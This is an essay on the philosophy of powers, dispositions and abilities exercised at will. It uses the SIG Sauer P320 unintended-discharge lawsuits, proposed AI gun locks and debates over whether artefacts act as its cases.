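# Technical capacities and human abilities exercised at will

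## Powers, triggers and abilities exercised at will

In philosophy, a power is anything that a thing or person can do or undergo, whether or not it is happening now. A loaded handgun on a table has the power to fire. The person sitting next to it has the power to pick it up and shoot, and also to speak French, blush and digest lunch, though most of these powers are not in use at any given moment. The person's power to shoot differs from the gun's power to fire because the person can decide whether to use it. The gun fires when something works its mechanism, and nothing in the gun determines whether that happens.

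Almost everyone accepts that deciding to shoot differs from what happens in the gun. Philosophers disagree about whether the decision is a more complex case of the same thing or something of a different kind. The same disagreement extends to much more complex artefacts, such as weapons that select their own targets and AI systems that carry out long tasks unattended.

Ferrero (2022) begins the introduction to *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* by distinguishing doings from mere happenings. A nosebleed happens to someone, while getting up after a fall is something a person does. People need to make this distinction before they can properly explain an event or blame anyone for it. Nobody asks a ball flying at them for a justification. In Ferrero's view, a dog that chases someone may have reasons but does not recognise them as reasons, so there is no point in asking it to justify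 itself, whereas a human pursuer owes an answer. If a gun on a table goes off and hurts someone, people hold responsible whoever loaded it, left it there or made it badly, rather than the gun. They assume that somebody had control of the gun and that the gun had no control of its own.

### Dispositions and what sets them off

A disposition is a power to behave in a certain way when a certain condition holds. The standard example is fragility, as when a glass is disposed to break when struck. The condition that sets off a disposition is its trigger, often called a "stimulus condition" in the literature. For a handgun's disposition to fire, this condition is usually a pull on the gun's trigger. The disposition to fire is also a technical capacity, a power that an artefact has because of its construction.

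Everyday words for dispositions are vague about triggers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a survey article, asks what exactly sets off fragility. Striking does, but what about twisting or shaking? Nor is it clear what the result has to be, since a fragile thing may shatter, splinter or, in the case of a house of cards, simply collapse. Philosophers therefore tend to work with dispositions that have the trigger and the result written into their names. The natural way to explain one of these is with a conditional:

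*x is disposed to break when struck if and only if x would break if struck.*

The formula is attractive because it explains how a glass that nobody ever strikes can still be fragile, without assuming the glass contains anything mysterious. The twentieth-century philosophers Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed its general form. However, the formula faces two kinds of counterexample.

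Suppose someone stuffs a crystal glass with styrofoam packing. The glass would not break if struck, so by the formula it has no disposition to break when struck. Yet it seems as fragile as before, and its fragility is the reason for packing it. The packing is a mask, which means that it prevents the disposition from manifesting but does not remove it.

Now take the packing away, and suppose instead that the glass would turn to steel the moment before a blow landed. Sitting on the shelf it is ordinary crystal, and disposed to break. If struck it would not break, because by then it would be steel. A change that removes a disposition just as something triggers it is a fink. (Finks can also work the other way round, and supply a disposition at the last moment to a thing that lacked it.)

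The philosopher David Lewis proposed a repair, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions. On a simplified version of his account, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it has some internal property that would combine with the blow to cause the breaking, provided the glass kept that property long enough. This covers the glass that turns to steel, because the blow would have broken it if its crystal structure had lasted. It does not obviously cover the packed glass, which keeps its structure throughout and survives anyway.

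Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the original formula by accepting its implication that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck. On their view, the glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing around it*, and the formula correctly implies this too. It follows that two glasses alike down to the last molecule can differ in whether they are disposed to break when struck, merely because one of them is in a box. Anyone who agrees with Lewis that a thing's dispositions depend on the thing alone will find this unacceptable. But all sides can accept that, for guns and people as well as glasses, what a thing would do in its present surroundings, with whatever protections are in place, is a poor guide to what it could do once those surroundings change.

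### Abilities

An ability is a power that relates an agent to an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) breaks this into two requirements. The power must belong to an agent, which rules out the powers of objects such as a glass or a gun. It must also be a power to *act*, which rules out many of the powers agents have. For example, someone who knows French has the power to understand a French sentence, but understanding a sentence, unlike speaking one, is not typically an action.

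Abilities can be general or specific. Two tennis players with the same training both have the general ability to serve, which they gained through training and keep wherever they go. If one is at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and the other is miles from any court with neither, only the first also has the specific ability to serve, because every condition for serving is already in place for her.

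Specific ability seems to be the kind that matters when people decide whom to blame. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, discusses the case of Ben, an excellent swimmer who has been tied to a chair and watches a child drown in a lake. In one sense Ben can still swim, but he is not able to save the child, which helps to explain why the death is not his fault. The ropes affect Ben roughly as the packing affects the glass, leaving the power intact but blocking its use. So the difference between general and specific ability is important for blame, but it does not by itself distinguish agents from things.

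The philosopher Alfred Mele drew a further distinction, between a simple ability and an intentional ability, which is the ability to do something on purpose and under one's own control. Someone who throws a fair die and gets a six had the simple ability to throw a six, since that is what happened, but lacked the intentional ability, since they could not have done it on purpose. Anthony Kenny, another philosopher of action, sometimes spelled "seize" correctly without being able to spell it. Kenny could never remember whether the word is an exception to the rule about *i* before *e*, so he guessed each time and got it right about half the time.

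Failure also does not show that an ability is missing. *Adaptive abilities* (Mayr and Vetter 2023) compares two archers. Anna, an expert, does everything right, but a gust of wind carries her arrow off course. She has still exercised an ability. Bela, a complete novice, hits the target by pure coincidence, without exercising any such ability.

*Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (Troquard, 2021) sets out a logic for recording what people, online services and software agents can do. One version tracks only results, so a single success confirms an ability and a single failed attempt cancels it. Troquard acknowledges that the success may have been an accident. Under this rule, Bela would be recorded as able to hit the target after his fluke, until his next miss, and Anna would be recorded as unable to hit it after the wind made her miss. Such a record may be enough for a marketplace that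 wants to know which dealer can supply a rare book. Finding out whether the dealer, or the software, was in control of the outcome would take a good deal more information, although control may well come in degrees and there may be no sharp line between luck and skill.

### What "at will" means

An agent exercises a power at will when they use it because they decide or try to, and would otherwise not use it. Small (2017), in *Agency and Practical Abilities*, observes that people speak French at will but do not understand it at will. A French speaker who clearly hears a remark in French cannot choose not to understand it. Blocking both ears would only prevent them from hearing the remark. But someone who can speak French does not have to do so just because an occasion arises.

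Small gives a second pair from sailing, where a sailor steers at will but does not recognise a shift in the wind at will, and adds that the members of each pair belong together. The power to understand French is part of the ability to speak it, and the power to recognise a shift in the wind is part of the ability to sail. An ability exercised at will can therefore contain powers that work more or less as the glass's fragility does, triggered by an overheard sentence or a change in the wind. A person can have both kinds of power, so the distinction between them does not simply separate people from things.

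"At will" concerns *whether* an agent does something, but control also includes *how* the agent does it. Mayr and Vetter complain that most theories of ability consider only the first, as if an agent chose to begin and the rest happened automatically. That may be adequate for raising an arm, but not for a 45-minute talk, in which a good speaker watches the audience and cuts material when time runs short. They call this adaptivity and think it is what makes a power an ability. In one of their examples, a compulsive birdwatcher may be very flexible about how to look for birds but have no flexibility about whether to look, and so may even search a desert where there are none. Skilful, responsive behaviour is thus weak evidence that a power is exercised at will.

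### What a definition cannot settle

The premise that only agents have abilities is a decision about how to use the word "ability". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities presents it this way, as a means of marking out the topic, and concedes that it is contentious and vague at the edges, since philosophers have not agreed on what counts as an action or an agent. Given this premise, a handgun has dispositions and technical capacities but no abilities, because it is not an agent. The argument is valid, but it establishes very little because it depends on that choice of definition.

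People do not follow this restriction in ordinary speech. Kittle collects sentences that apply "able to" or "can" to lifeless things. They concern which proteins enzymes can digest, whether a detector can find the Higgs boson, how much water warm air can hold and whether an asteroid can wipe out many species. A reviewer suggested that these sentences use "able" differently from "Dina is able to drive". Kittle answers that the rival theory under discussion was also meant to cover subjects that are not obviously agents. Kittle also points to an older, broader idea of action, on which anything that causes a change acts, including the asteroid.

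The examples show that the phrase "able to" is not a test of agency, but they don't show that an enzyme has the same kind of ability as a French speaker. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid noticed that people say the wind blows and the sea rages, and he attributed this to mistaken beliefs about where the power lay. Someone could explain the detector example in the same way, but grammar can't settle whether they would be right.

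Even when applied only to agents, the word "ability" has no natural boundary. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, counts smelling, digesting and producing saliva as abilities. There is good reason for this, since doctors and patients talk of someone losing the ability to digest food. Jaster calls these non-agentive abilities and notes that other writers would exclude them. One can restrict the word to actions, apply it to everything agents do, or extend it to asteroids, but the choice does not change what a gun or a person can do.

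Philosophers disagree about whether a power exercised at will differs in kind from one that a trigger sets off. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* describes two camps. The "New Dispositionalists" hold that abilities are dispositions, closely related to fragility. Their view descends from an older one, that someone can do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. Helen Steward and others hold instead that an ability is a two-way power, a single power to do a thing or to refrain. Small also doubts that abilities are dispositions, and cites Ruth Millikan's complaint that modern philosophers moved unthinkingly from abilities to capacities and from capacities to dispositions.

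Whether an artefact could have a power that it exercises at will is a separate question. Even if such powers differ from others only in degree, a handgun may be far from having one, because nothing in it resembles deciding or trying. If they differ in kind, that alone would not show that artefacts cannot have them. Ferrero leaves the question open, and lists robots with plants, single cells and social institutions as candidates for agency that philosophers still dispute.

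A further question is whether responsibility requires powers of this sort. Ben's case suggests that what an agent is able to do matters for blame. But most people think a dog can chase or not chase, and a dog owes nobody an explanation, so exercising powers at will would not be enough for responsibility. It may not be necessary either. Ferrero suspects that talk of doing things at will overemphasizes free choice, when responding to reasons may be more central to human agency. For example, a person who sees a decisive reason to call an ambulance, and calls one, has hardly made a discretionary choice between two options.

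### Controlling a tool and controlling oneself

The ambiguity of "control" causes trouble in all of these debates. A person who picks up the handgun has a user's control of a tool, because where it points and whether it fires depend on what the person does. The person also has an agent's control of their own acts, such as the movements of their hand. Improving a user's control of a tool doesn't give the tool control of its own acts. Better brakes, for example, improve a driver's control of a car without giving the car any control of its own. The two kinds of control can even compete, because when a machine determines something itself, its user no longer determines it directly.

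However, agents with less direct control may still be in control. Ferrero points out that agents often let events take their course, as when they coast downhill or let the wind fill a sail, and remain in control as long as they are watching and are able and ready to step in. The same could be true of a machine's user, provided the user is actually watching and ready to step in.

Some writers prefer not to separate the person from the gun. A FutureLearn course text describes an angry person who wants revenge but is not strong enough to take it. It calls both the person and the gun "actants", the first with an intention and the second with a function, and says they join to form a new actant whose programme is killing. *Finkish Dispositions* also allows a pair to have a disposition. In it, Lewis imagines a disc that would give Lewis a sensation of yellow if the two came together. The disc could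 be disposed to affect Lewis, Lewis could be disposed to respond, or the pair could have a disposition of its own, and Lewis thinks the choice makes no difference in straightforward cases. It may make no difference for predicting a shooting either, but it matters for control, because the gun does nothing by itself, while a person without the gun is still angry and still has to decide what to do.

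## A handgun, with and without a lock that can refuse to fire

A pistol is simple enough that one can follow every step from the trigger pull to the shot. The SIG Sauer P320, which many American police officers carry, is a good example because years of lawsuits have put its inner workings on the public record. *Colwell v. Sig Sauer, Inc.* (2026), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes the mechanism in detail.

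Cocking the pistol tensions a spring-loaded pin, called the striker, and moves a cartridge into the chamber. A small catch, the sear, holds the striker back. Another part, the striker safety lock, blocks the striker's path in case the sear slips. The first part of a trigger pull moves the safety lock out of the way, and the rest moves the sear. The striker then springs forward and hits the cartridge, the powder burns, and the expanding gas pushes the bullet down the barrel. The recoil cocks the pistol for the next shot.

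The capacity to fire is therefore a disposition, and for a loaded and cocked pistol it seems to fit the simple formula that philosophers have used for fragility:

*the pistol is disposed to fire when its trigger moves fully back if and only if it would fire if its trigger moved fully back.*

The formula includes only the movement of the trigger. The mechanism works the same way whether a finger or a drawstring moves the trigger, and whether or not the person using their finger means to shoot.

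Some versions of the P320 have a safety catch, a thumb switch that blocks the trigger. When the catch is on, pressing the trigger does not fire the pistol. The catch can be called a mask, like the packing around a glass, because the striker is still under tension and the cartridge is still in the chamber. The pistol will fire as usual if someone switches the catch off and pulls the trigger. But the catch is part of the pistol, whereas the packing is outside the glass. Someone who thinks that a thing's dispositions depend on its internal make-up could therefore say that switching the catch on removes the disposition to fire and switching it off restores it. Calling the catch a mask seems better, because it doesn't change the parts that do the firing, but either description fits the facts.

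The striker safety lock inside the pistol is also a mask, and the trigger itself removes it. An ordinary pull moves the lock out of the striker's path and then releases the striker. Part of the argument about the P320 is whether one of these steps can happen without the other.

### What sets off a P320

More than 2.5 million of Sig Sauer's P320 pistols had been sold by 2024. WBUR (2024) reported that dozens of civilians and police officers had sued the company since 2018 over unintentional shootings. Some of them say that the pistol fired without a trigger pull. One was Kyle Guay, whose P320 shot him in the leg as he tried to unholster it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Kyle Guay v. Sig Sauer, Inc* (2022). Sig Sauer denies that the pistol can do this, and a jury found for the company in Guay's case. Legal Newsline's *Plaintiff in failed gun mishap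 lawsuit wants new trial against SIG Sauer* reported that the judge thought Guay's account credible but ruled that he had not proved a violation of the state's deceptive trade practices law.

Even if Guay was right, it would still be true, in the philosopher's sense, that the gun fired only when triggered. Something, perhaps a jolt, must have released the striker, and whatever released it was the trigger. In this broad sense, the claim is too weak for any lawsuit to refute. People who carry a loaded pistol on their hip want the more specific assurance that it fires only when the metal trigger moves, and preferably only when a finger moves it.

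In 2017 an online gun shop raised concerns that the P320 could also fire when dropped at certain angles. Sig Sauer then offered a voluntary upgrade that changed the trigger and striker, though it maintains that the original design was safe, according to Connecticut Public (2024).

In the case before the Second Circuit, both sides accepted that a P320 cannot fire unless something presses its trigger, but they disagreed about what had pressed it. Michael Colwell, a police sergeant in Troy, New York, was on a training exercise when his pistol shot him in the right leg. He testified that he had already holstered the gun and was reaching across his body for a simulation taser. According to the emergency responders' report, he was still holstering it. Colwell's side argued that an unknown object had pressed the trigger inside the holster, while Sig Sauer's expert blamed Colwell's handling of the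 gun.

James Tertin, a gunsmith who gave evidence for Colwell, thought that jostling could break the sear's hold on the striker. The two parts overlap by 0.04 inches, less than the thickness of a dime. He also said the safety lock moves aside when the trigger travels less than a tenth of an inch, under 1.5 pounds of pressure. Sig Sauer's expert measured a full pull at about 6.4 pounds.

If Tertin is right, the P320 has two dispositions to fire. It fires when the trigger moves fully back, as its designers intended. It also fires when light pressure on the trigger removes the mask while a jolt shakes the sear loose, releasing the striker. The plaintiff in an earlier appeal, *Slatowski*, explained his own accident this way. Judge Richard Sullivan, dissenting in Colwell's case, pointed out that nobody had tested whether holstering a P320 and reaching across the body could jolt the sear loose.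 That is a serious gap, because whether the second disposition could explain Colwell's accident depends on how big a jolt it needs.

Tertin's proposed remedies included a tabbed trigger, the most common safety on pistols of this type. The trigger has a small tab in the middle, and the rest of it cannot move until something presses the tab. Unlike a thumb switch, which masks the pistol's disposition to fire, the tab narrows the condition that makes it fire, so an object brushing the edge of the trigger no longer fires the pistol.

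All three appeal judges agreed that the lower court could exclude the experts' opinions on what caused Colwell's injury, because the experts knew so little about the accident. Two held that a jury could still examine the pistol and the holster and decide whether a tab would probably have prevented the injury. Sullivan objected that a pen cap and a strand of clothing would press a trigger in different ways, so jurors who did not know which object was involved could only guess. In November 2026, a jury found for Colwell. Sig Sauer plans to appeal, and its lawyer said there was "no credible evidence" that anything but Colwell's finger had pulled the trigger, according to AmmoSight's *Sig Sauer to Seek Post-Trial Relief, Appeal New York P320 Verdict* (2026).

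Other juries have disagreed about the P320. In June 2024 a Georgia jury returned the first verdict against Sig Sauer over the pistol, finding its design negligent partly because it lacked a trigger safety. A judge upheld the $2.35 million award the following February, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Judge upholds $2.35M verdict against Sig Sauer over pistol shooting in Georgia* (2025). In November 2024 another jury awarded $11 million to Abrahams, a Philadelphia man, though ASIS International, an association for security professionals, later reported that a court had vacated the penalty against the company. In August 2026 a Maine jury unanimously found that a detective had failed to prove any defect or negligence, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Finds No Gun Defect, Sides With Sig Sauer* (2026). Sig Sauer says it has won 26 dismissals or defence verdicts.

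The Abrahams case comes closest to separating whether a pistol worked as designed from whether its maker was at fault. In its statement on the verdict, Sig Sauer (2024) said Abrahams had agreed that the trigger moved fully back under at least seven pounds of force, and that the pistol then fired, as it is designed to. The jury still found against the company, although by the company's account it also found that Abrahams's own negligence had contributed. A jury can therefore fault a pistol's makers even when the pistol works exactly as they intended, because they chose the conditions under which it fires.

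Owners whose pistols have never misfired have also sued. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ordered the dismissal of one such case in July 2026. According to Sig Sauer's *Federal Court of Appeals Orders Dismissal of P320 Class Action Lawsuit* (2026), the court held that a buyer must experience an actual defect and cannot claim damages for one that might appear later. A court can accept that a pistol is disposed to misfire, even if it never does, and still award nothing until the disposition causes harm.

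The armed forces use two versions of the pistol, the M17 and the M18. After a shot from an M18 killed an airman in July 2025, parts of the Air Force withdrew the gun and the whole service inspected its stock. The inspectors found no sign of a condition that could have caused an "uncommanded discharge" (Slayton, 2026, *Final Air Force review finds M18 pistols 'safe, reliable'*). The Pentagon also called the M18 "safe and reliable" in August 2026, and officials blamed the worries on speculation and online misinformation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon dubs M18 handgun ‘safe and reliable’ after review*).

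Sig Sauer says the military inspected 113,479 guns. The inspection is good evidence against widespread wear or bad manufacture, but weaker evidence against the complaint in Colwell's case that a P320 in perfect order fires too easily when something brushes the trigger. The military pistols also have a thumb safety. In a complaint for other plaintiffs, the law firm Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky (2025) alleges that Sig Sauer told the Army the safety would reduce the risk of unintended discharges, and that most P320s sold to police and civilians do not have one.

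The same question has come up in a criminal court. Brent Metz, a Colorado man, shot and injured a teenager with a P320 and said it was an accident. According to Denver7, the jury had to decide whether Metz was reckless or the gun was defective. Courthouse News' *Jury finds Colorado man guilty of firearm felony after shooting teen* (2025) reports that the jury convicted him of illegally discharging a firearm and of assault. In all of these cases, the choice was between blaming the person who carried the gun and blaming the company that made it. Nobody proposed that the gun was at fault in the way that Metz or Sig Sauer might be.

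### Locks that recognise a person or a scene

A smart gun unlocks only for an authorised user. Cohen describes two kinds: biometric guns, such as the Biofire Smart Gun, and guns that detect a radio signal from something the user wears, such as a ring. Few guns work this way, and makers face little legal pressure to change that in New Hampshire, Sig Sauer's home state. A law signed there in May 2025 limits lawsuits over the absence of certain features, including user recognition and tabbed triggers, according to ASIS International.

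A lock that recognises the gun's owner would not stop an owner who wants to commit murder. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes a lock that would. In its imagined example, an AI system is watching when the gunman who attacked a Walmart in El Paso arrives in the car park with a rifle. The system determines that shooting anyone there would be wrong, rules out self-defence and locks the rifle. When the police arrive, the same kind of system leaves their guns working.

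The system reaches these results by proving theorems in a formal logic that can express what people know, intend and ought to do. Its main premise has the form

*Φ → O(a, ¬α)*

where *a* is a person, *α* is an action such as firing, and *O(a, ¬α)* means that *a* ought not to do *α*. The condition *Φ* is that the action would deprive an innocent person of any chance to pursue their goals, which is what the authors think makes killing wrong. If the program can prove that the shot is forbidden, it looks for an exception. If it finds none, the gun locks.

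The exception comes from the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle about actions with both good and bad effects. In the paper's version, the action must not be forbidden in itself, and it must do enough good on balance. The person must intend only the good effects, must not use the bad effects as a means of achieving them, and must wish that the situation did not require the action. In two simple simulations on a laptop, the program took less than a second to prove that it must lock the attacker's gun, and three seconds to prove that it must not lock the gun of an officer whose shot would kill the attacker and save four others.

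These results show that the reasoning is feasible once someone has supplied the facts, but getting the facts is much harder. By the paper's own account, the system must be able to find out what the person holding the gun intends, and the simulations do not show how it could. The conditions can also give strange results. Suppose an officer has a clear shot at the attacker but hates him and wants him dead. The officer then intends the bad effect as well as the good one, so the exception fails and the gun locks, even though the bystanders still need saving and a colleague who did not want the attacker dead would be allowed to take the same shot.

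A more recent proposal relies on identifying the target rather than reading minds. In Verfassungsblog's *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (2026), Zaid Al-Ali argues for "limited-target firearms", which would use AI to recognise certain categories of target and would not fire at them. If a panicking soldier aimed at a shadow that was actually a child, the trigger would lock. Al-Ali says this is now possible, but infers it from weapons that already track targets and does not describe a working prototype.

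Al-Ali compares the lock with automatic emergency braking in cars, which many countries require even though it limits what drivers can do and sometimes goes wrong. Al-Ali admits that the guns would also make mistakes, and thinks they should be judged by whether they reduce harm overall. That seems fair, but the comparison with brakes is imperfect. Drivers almost never want to crash, so the brakes usually do what the driver would have wanted, whereas the lock would often have to stop people from doing what they were trying to do. Those people would have a reason to defeat it. Bringsjord and colleagues expect hackers to try, and suggest building the ethical controls into hardware that nobody can alter.

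### Is refusing more than a longer list of conditions?

The behaviour of any of these guns fits in a small table. It assumes that the gun is loaded, cocked and in working order.

| Has the trigger been pulled? | Does the lock classify the use as permitted? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The gun fires |
| Yes | No | The gun does not fire |
| No | Yes | The gun does not fire |
| No | No | The gun does not fire |

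The gun fires in only one row, and every row has exactly one outcome. People would describe the second row as the gun refusing to fire. The wording of the middle column matters because the lock can make mistakes. If the column recorded whether the use really was permitted, some rows would have two possible outcomes, since the gun might lock when a homeowner pulled the trigger in lawful self-defence, or fail to lock when a murderer did. Such an error would no more be a decision by the gun than a wrong temperature reading is a decision by a thermostat.

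An ordinary safety catch would produce the same table, with "Is the catch off?" in the middle column. The AI lock seems to add only a more complicated way of filling in that column. When people say that a vending machine refuses a bent coin, they mean that the coin failed a test.

One objection is that "a longer list" understates what the AI lock does. Nobody could write out every scene in which a limited-target firearm should lock, and a good lock would have to handle scenes its designers never imagined. That would be a real achievement, but each row would still have only one outcome. A pocket calculator likewise gives only one answer for each sum, even when nobody has added those numbers before.

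A better objection is that a complete table for a human being, with columns for everything the person wants, believes and notices, might also have one outcome in every row. Many philosophers think people could refuse things even then. If they are right, the table alone can't show that the lock isn't refusing, and the difference between the lock and a person must lie in what the columns contain.

An armourer who refuses to give a drunk soldier a rifle cares what happens to the soldier, could reconsider the rule, and can be asked to justify the decision. The lock that Bringsjord and colleagues describe responds to some of the same facts as the armourer would, such as whether a life is in danger, and its program can produce a proof, which resembles a justification. But the researchers chose the ethical theory from which the proof starts, and nothing in the design allows the program to question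 that theory. Anyone who thinks the lock was wrong would have to take it up with them.

Al-Ali writes that a limited-target firearm would take some agency away from the user without giving it to the AI. Some of the control would go to the people who decide which categories of target the gun will not fire at. If legislators required such locks, they and the manufacturers would make part of each user's decision in advance.

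### What makes a capacity technical

Many things have dispositions that nobody gave them. A rock on a hillside is disposed to roll and can kill someone, but that doesn't make it a weapon. The pistol's capacity to fire is different because people designed the pistol to have it and want to use it.

*Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes dispositions, functions and capabilities. A disposition depends on a thing's physical make-up, so the thing can lose it only through a physical change. A function is a disposition that explains why the thing exists. The heart has a function because it evolved to pump blood, and a pistol has one because people made it to fire. A capability is a disposition that someone has an interest in seeing exercised. The alleged defect in the P320 would be a disposition but neither a function nor a capability. If the pistol is disposed to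 fire when something brushes its trigger, that disposition depends on the same striker and sear as the intended one, but the designers did not build the pistol to do this, and nobody carrying it wants it to.

The interest need not be a good one. One author's earlier definition required a capability to be good for its bearer or the bearer's wider community. The newer account is broader, so a rifle's power to kill shoppers could count as a capability relative to the gunman's interests. The shoppers have the opposite interest, which an AI lock would serve.

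Permission to use a gun is not a disposition, because a police chief can suspend an officer by signing a form, without physically changing the officer or the gun. Beverley and colleagues would call the officer's position a role, because it depends on circumstances outside the officer. A smart gun has to represent that role physically, for example as a stored fingerprint, so a suspended officer can still fire the gun until someone deletes the print.

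Lawson (2008), in *An Ontology of Technology*, similarly distinguishes technical objects from social ones. Technical objects depend on people for their design and use, but social relations are not essential to their causal powers. A loaded pistol would still fire if every law and police force vanished, but a police badge would no longer give its wearer any authority. Lawson describes design as recombining properties of existing things into an object with particular powers. In the P320, those properties include the spring's tendency to expand and the powder's tendency to burn. Lawson also thinks that what people call an artefact's function is better understood as the way it extends human capabilities. A pistol, for example, lets someone injure a person they could not reach.

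A maker's intention may not be enough to make something a gun. Someone who whittles a stick, sincerely intending to make a magic wand, has made an artefact, but not one that does magic. On a capacity-based account, a thing belongs to a kind such as *gun* because of what it can do, although someone must have made it on purpose for it to be an artefact at all. A pistol with its safety catch on can still count as a gun on this account, because its capacity is only masked, and perhaps the same is true of a jammed one. A solid metal block in the shape of a pistol never had the capacity, so it would be a replica whatever the factory intended.

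### Do guns act?

Everyone in this debate accepts that guns affect what people do. Vera (2023), in *Concealed Carry, Agency, and Attention in a Technocratic Context*, notes that even people who say "guns don't kill people, people kill people" readily admit in conversation that a gun's presence can change how a heated argument ends. The disagreement is about whether this makes the gun a participant in the killing or just part of the situation in which a person kills.

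Bruno Latour, a French philosopher and sociologist, proposed that a person and a gun join to form a new actant. Vera quotes his claim that "you are different with a gun in your hand", and that the gun is different too, because it has entered a relationship with its holder. The US Marine Corps has taught recruits something similar since 1942. Its Rifleman's Creed includes the line "My rifle, without me, is useless", and also states that the Marine is useless without the rifle and that the two will become part of each other. This is plausible as a description of training, since a Marine who has practised for months handles a rifle almost like a limb, but it doesn't follow that the rifle shares in the decision to fire it.

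In the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's view, "moral agency is distributed over both humans and technological artefacts". In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) reconstruct the argument for this view from three premises and reject all three.

The first premise is that artefacts actively shape how people perceive and act, which Verbeek calls mediation. A thermal camera shows where a house loses heat but hides the colour of its front door. A revolving door keeps out the wind but also blocks people in wheelchairs. Peterson and Spahn accept that artefacts have such effects, including unforeseen ones, but deny that the artefacts are active. They think the active party is whoever decided to make or sell them. The people suing Sig Sauer reason in much the same way when they trace an unintended shot to a decision about triggers.

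Verbeek's second premise is that humans and technologies no longer exist separately. Taken literally, this is false, as Peterson and Spahn point out, because a solar-powered satellite would still exist for decades if every human died. Verbeek probably means that technology helps to determine what people count as a subject or an object, as when an ultrasound scan presents a foetus as a possible patient. Peterson and Spahn reply that this concerns how people form their beliefs. The Pope also influences what people believe, but nobody concludes from this that they and the Pope don't exist separately.

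The third premise is that technologies have intentionality, meaning roughly that they are directed towards something. For example, people write slowly with a fountain pen and so tend to think over each sentence, while a word processor encourages them to rewrite. Peterson and Spahn agree that pens and word processors influence writers, but reply that a path through an Alpine valley also steers people in one direction and has no intentions. This reply works against the claim that artefacts have intentions like a person's, but not against the weaker claim that a gun makes some uses much easier than others. The weaker claim may be all that many people mean when they blame guns.

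Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers try to capture this weaker claim without holding artefacts responsible for anything. In their view, artefacts are morally relevant because they change a person's action scheme, meaning the set of actions open to that person in a situation and how attractive each one is. A gun changes an angry person's action scheme by making killing easier than with bare hands and by adding the option of killing from across a room. An AI lock would remove that option.

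Peterson and Spahn object that this standard is too easy to meet, since flowers and volcanoes also change what people can do. One could answer that guns, unlike volcanoes, are designed to give people new options. This is a good reason to hold designers to account, but it has little bearing on the gun itself. Peterson and Spahn settle on their Weak Neutrality Thesis, which holds that artefacts can affect how one should judge an action but are never moral agents and never bear responsibility. For instance, pulling the trigger of an empty pistol in a shop may be harmless, while doing the same with a loaded one may be murder.

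The American philosopher Joseph Pitt defended a stronger kind of neutrality, under the slogan that guns don't kill, people do. He argued that values belong to people and that artefacts contain none. Someone who examined every part of a pistol would find a striker and a sear but no values. If the pistol did contain values, it would be unclear whose they were, because many designers, managers and customers influenced it. A critic can reply that the pistol's parts are arranged to drive a bullet into a body, which suits it to some purposes far better than others. Pitt can accept this as a description of what the pistol can do and still hold that people judge whether doing it is good or bad. On that reading, he and the critic disagree mainly about whether to call the pistol "neutral", a word that can make a dangerous design sound harmless.

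A more basic question than moral agency is whether a gun does anything at all. In *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), John Hyman takes the broad view that to act is to cause a change, so lifeless things act all the time. Acid acts when it dissolves a metal, and a pistol acts when it fires a bullet. This doesn't imply that the pistol has a mind, because Hyman treats causing change as only one aspect of human agency and deals separately with acting voluntarily, intentionally and for reasons.

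Thomas Reid held that only a being with a will has active power in the strict sense, and that applying active verbs to anything else misuses them. He attributed talk of a raging sea to a mistake. Hyman and Reid could agree about every movement of a pistol's trigger, sear and striker and still disagree about whether "the pistol fired the bullet" reports an action or is just a convenient way of talking. Hyman's usage, in which inanimate things can act, is closer to ordinary speech and to chemistry, where acids and solvents are called agents. But Reid also claimed that a power to do something implies a power not to do it, and that claim does not depend on how people use verbs. A pistol lacks this power with or without a lock, because once the trigger is back and any lock is open, it can only fire.

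## A person who can raise an arm or leave it down

Suppose the chair of a committee asks everyone in favour of a motion to raise a hand. Nadia, a member, has heard the chair, and nobody is holding her arm. She can raise it or leave it down. Some philosophers say she differs from the pistol because she has a two-way power, meaning that it is up to her whether she acts or refrains. The pistol has only a one-way power to fire, so it must fire once the conditions for firing hold.

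Reid's claim about active power belongs to this tradition. The tradition's modern defenders usually trace it to two short passages in Book Theta of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, though it is doubtful whether Aristotle meant what they take the passages to mean.

### Aristotle's doctor

In the *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *Philosophy*, Baron-Schmitt and colleagues (2026) begin the history of two-way powers with Plato. In *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues that truthful people and liars are the same kind of person, because telling the truth about a calculation and lying about it require the same expertise in arithmetic.

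Aristotle makes a similar point about medicine in chapter 2 of Book Theta. Something hot can only heat, but a doctor's knowledge can produce either health or disease. Aristotle calls the first power non-rational and the second rational. He explains the difference by saying that an account of health also reveals what its absence is. For example, a doctor who knows which dose of a drug will steady a patient's heart will probably know which dose will stop it.

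In chapter 5, Aristotle asks what makes a rational power produce one effect and not the other. A fire next to some wax heats it if nothing is in the way. If a doctor's knowledge worked the same way, being next to a patient would make it produce health and disease at the same time, because it is a power to produce both. This is impossible, so something else must determine which one it produces, and Aristotle says that it is desire or choice.

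The argument shows that a power with two opposite effects needs something to select one of them, but not that the selection could have gone either way. Aristotle adds that people in the right circumstances will do whichever of two things they decisively desire. If so, we can describe the doctor with a table like the locked gun's four-row table, adding a column for what the doctor wants, and every row could still have a single outcome.

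Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, recognises this difficulty and suggests a way round it. Saying that Nadia wanted to raise her arm might just be another way of saying that she raised it voluntarily. Her desire would then not be a further condition that has to hold before she acts, in the way that a certain temperature may have to be reached before a chemical reaction occurs. But Steward doubts that Aristotle ever thought this.

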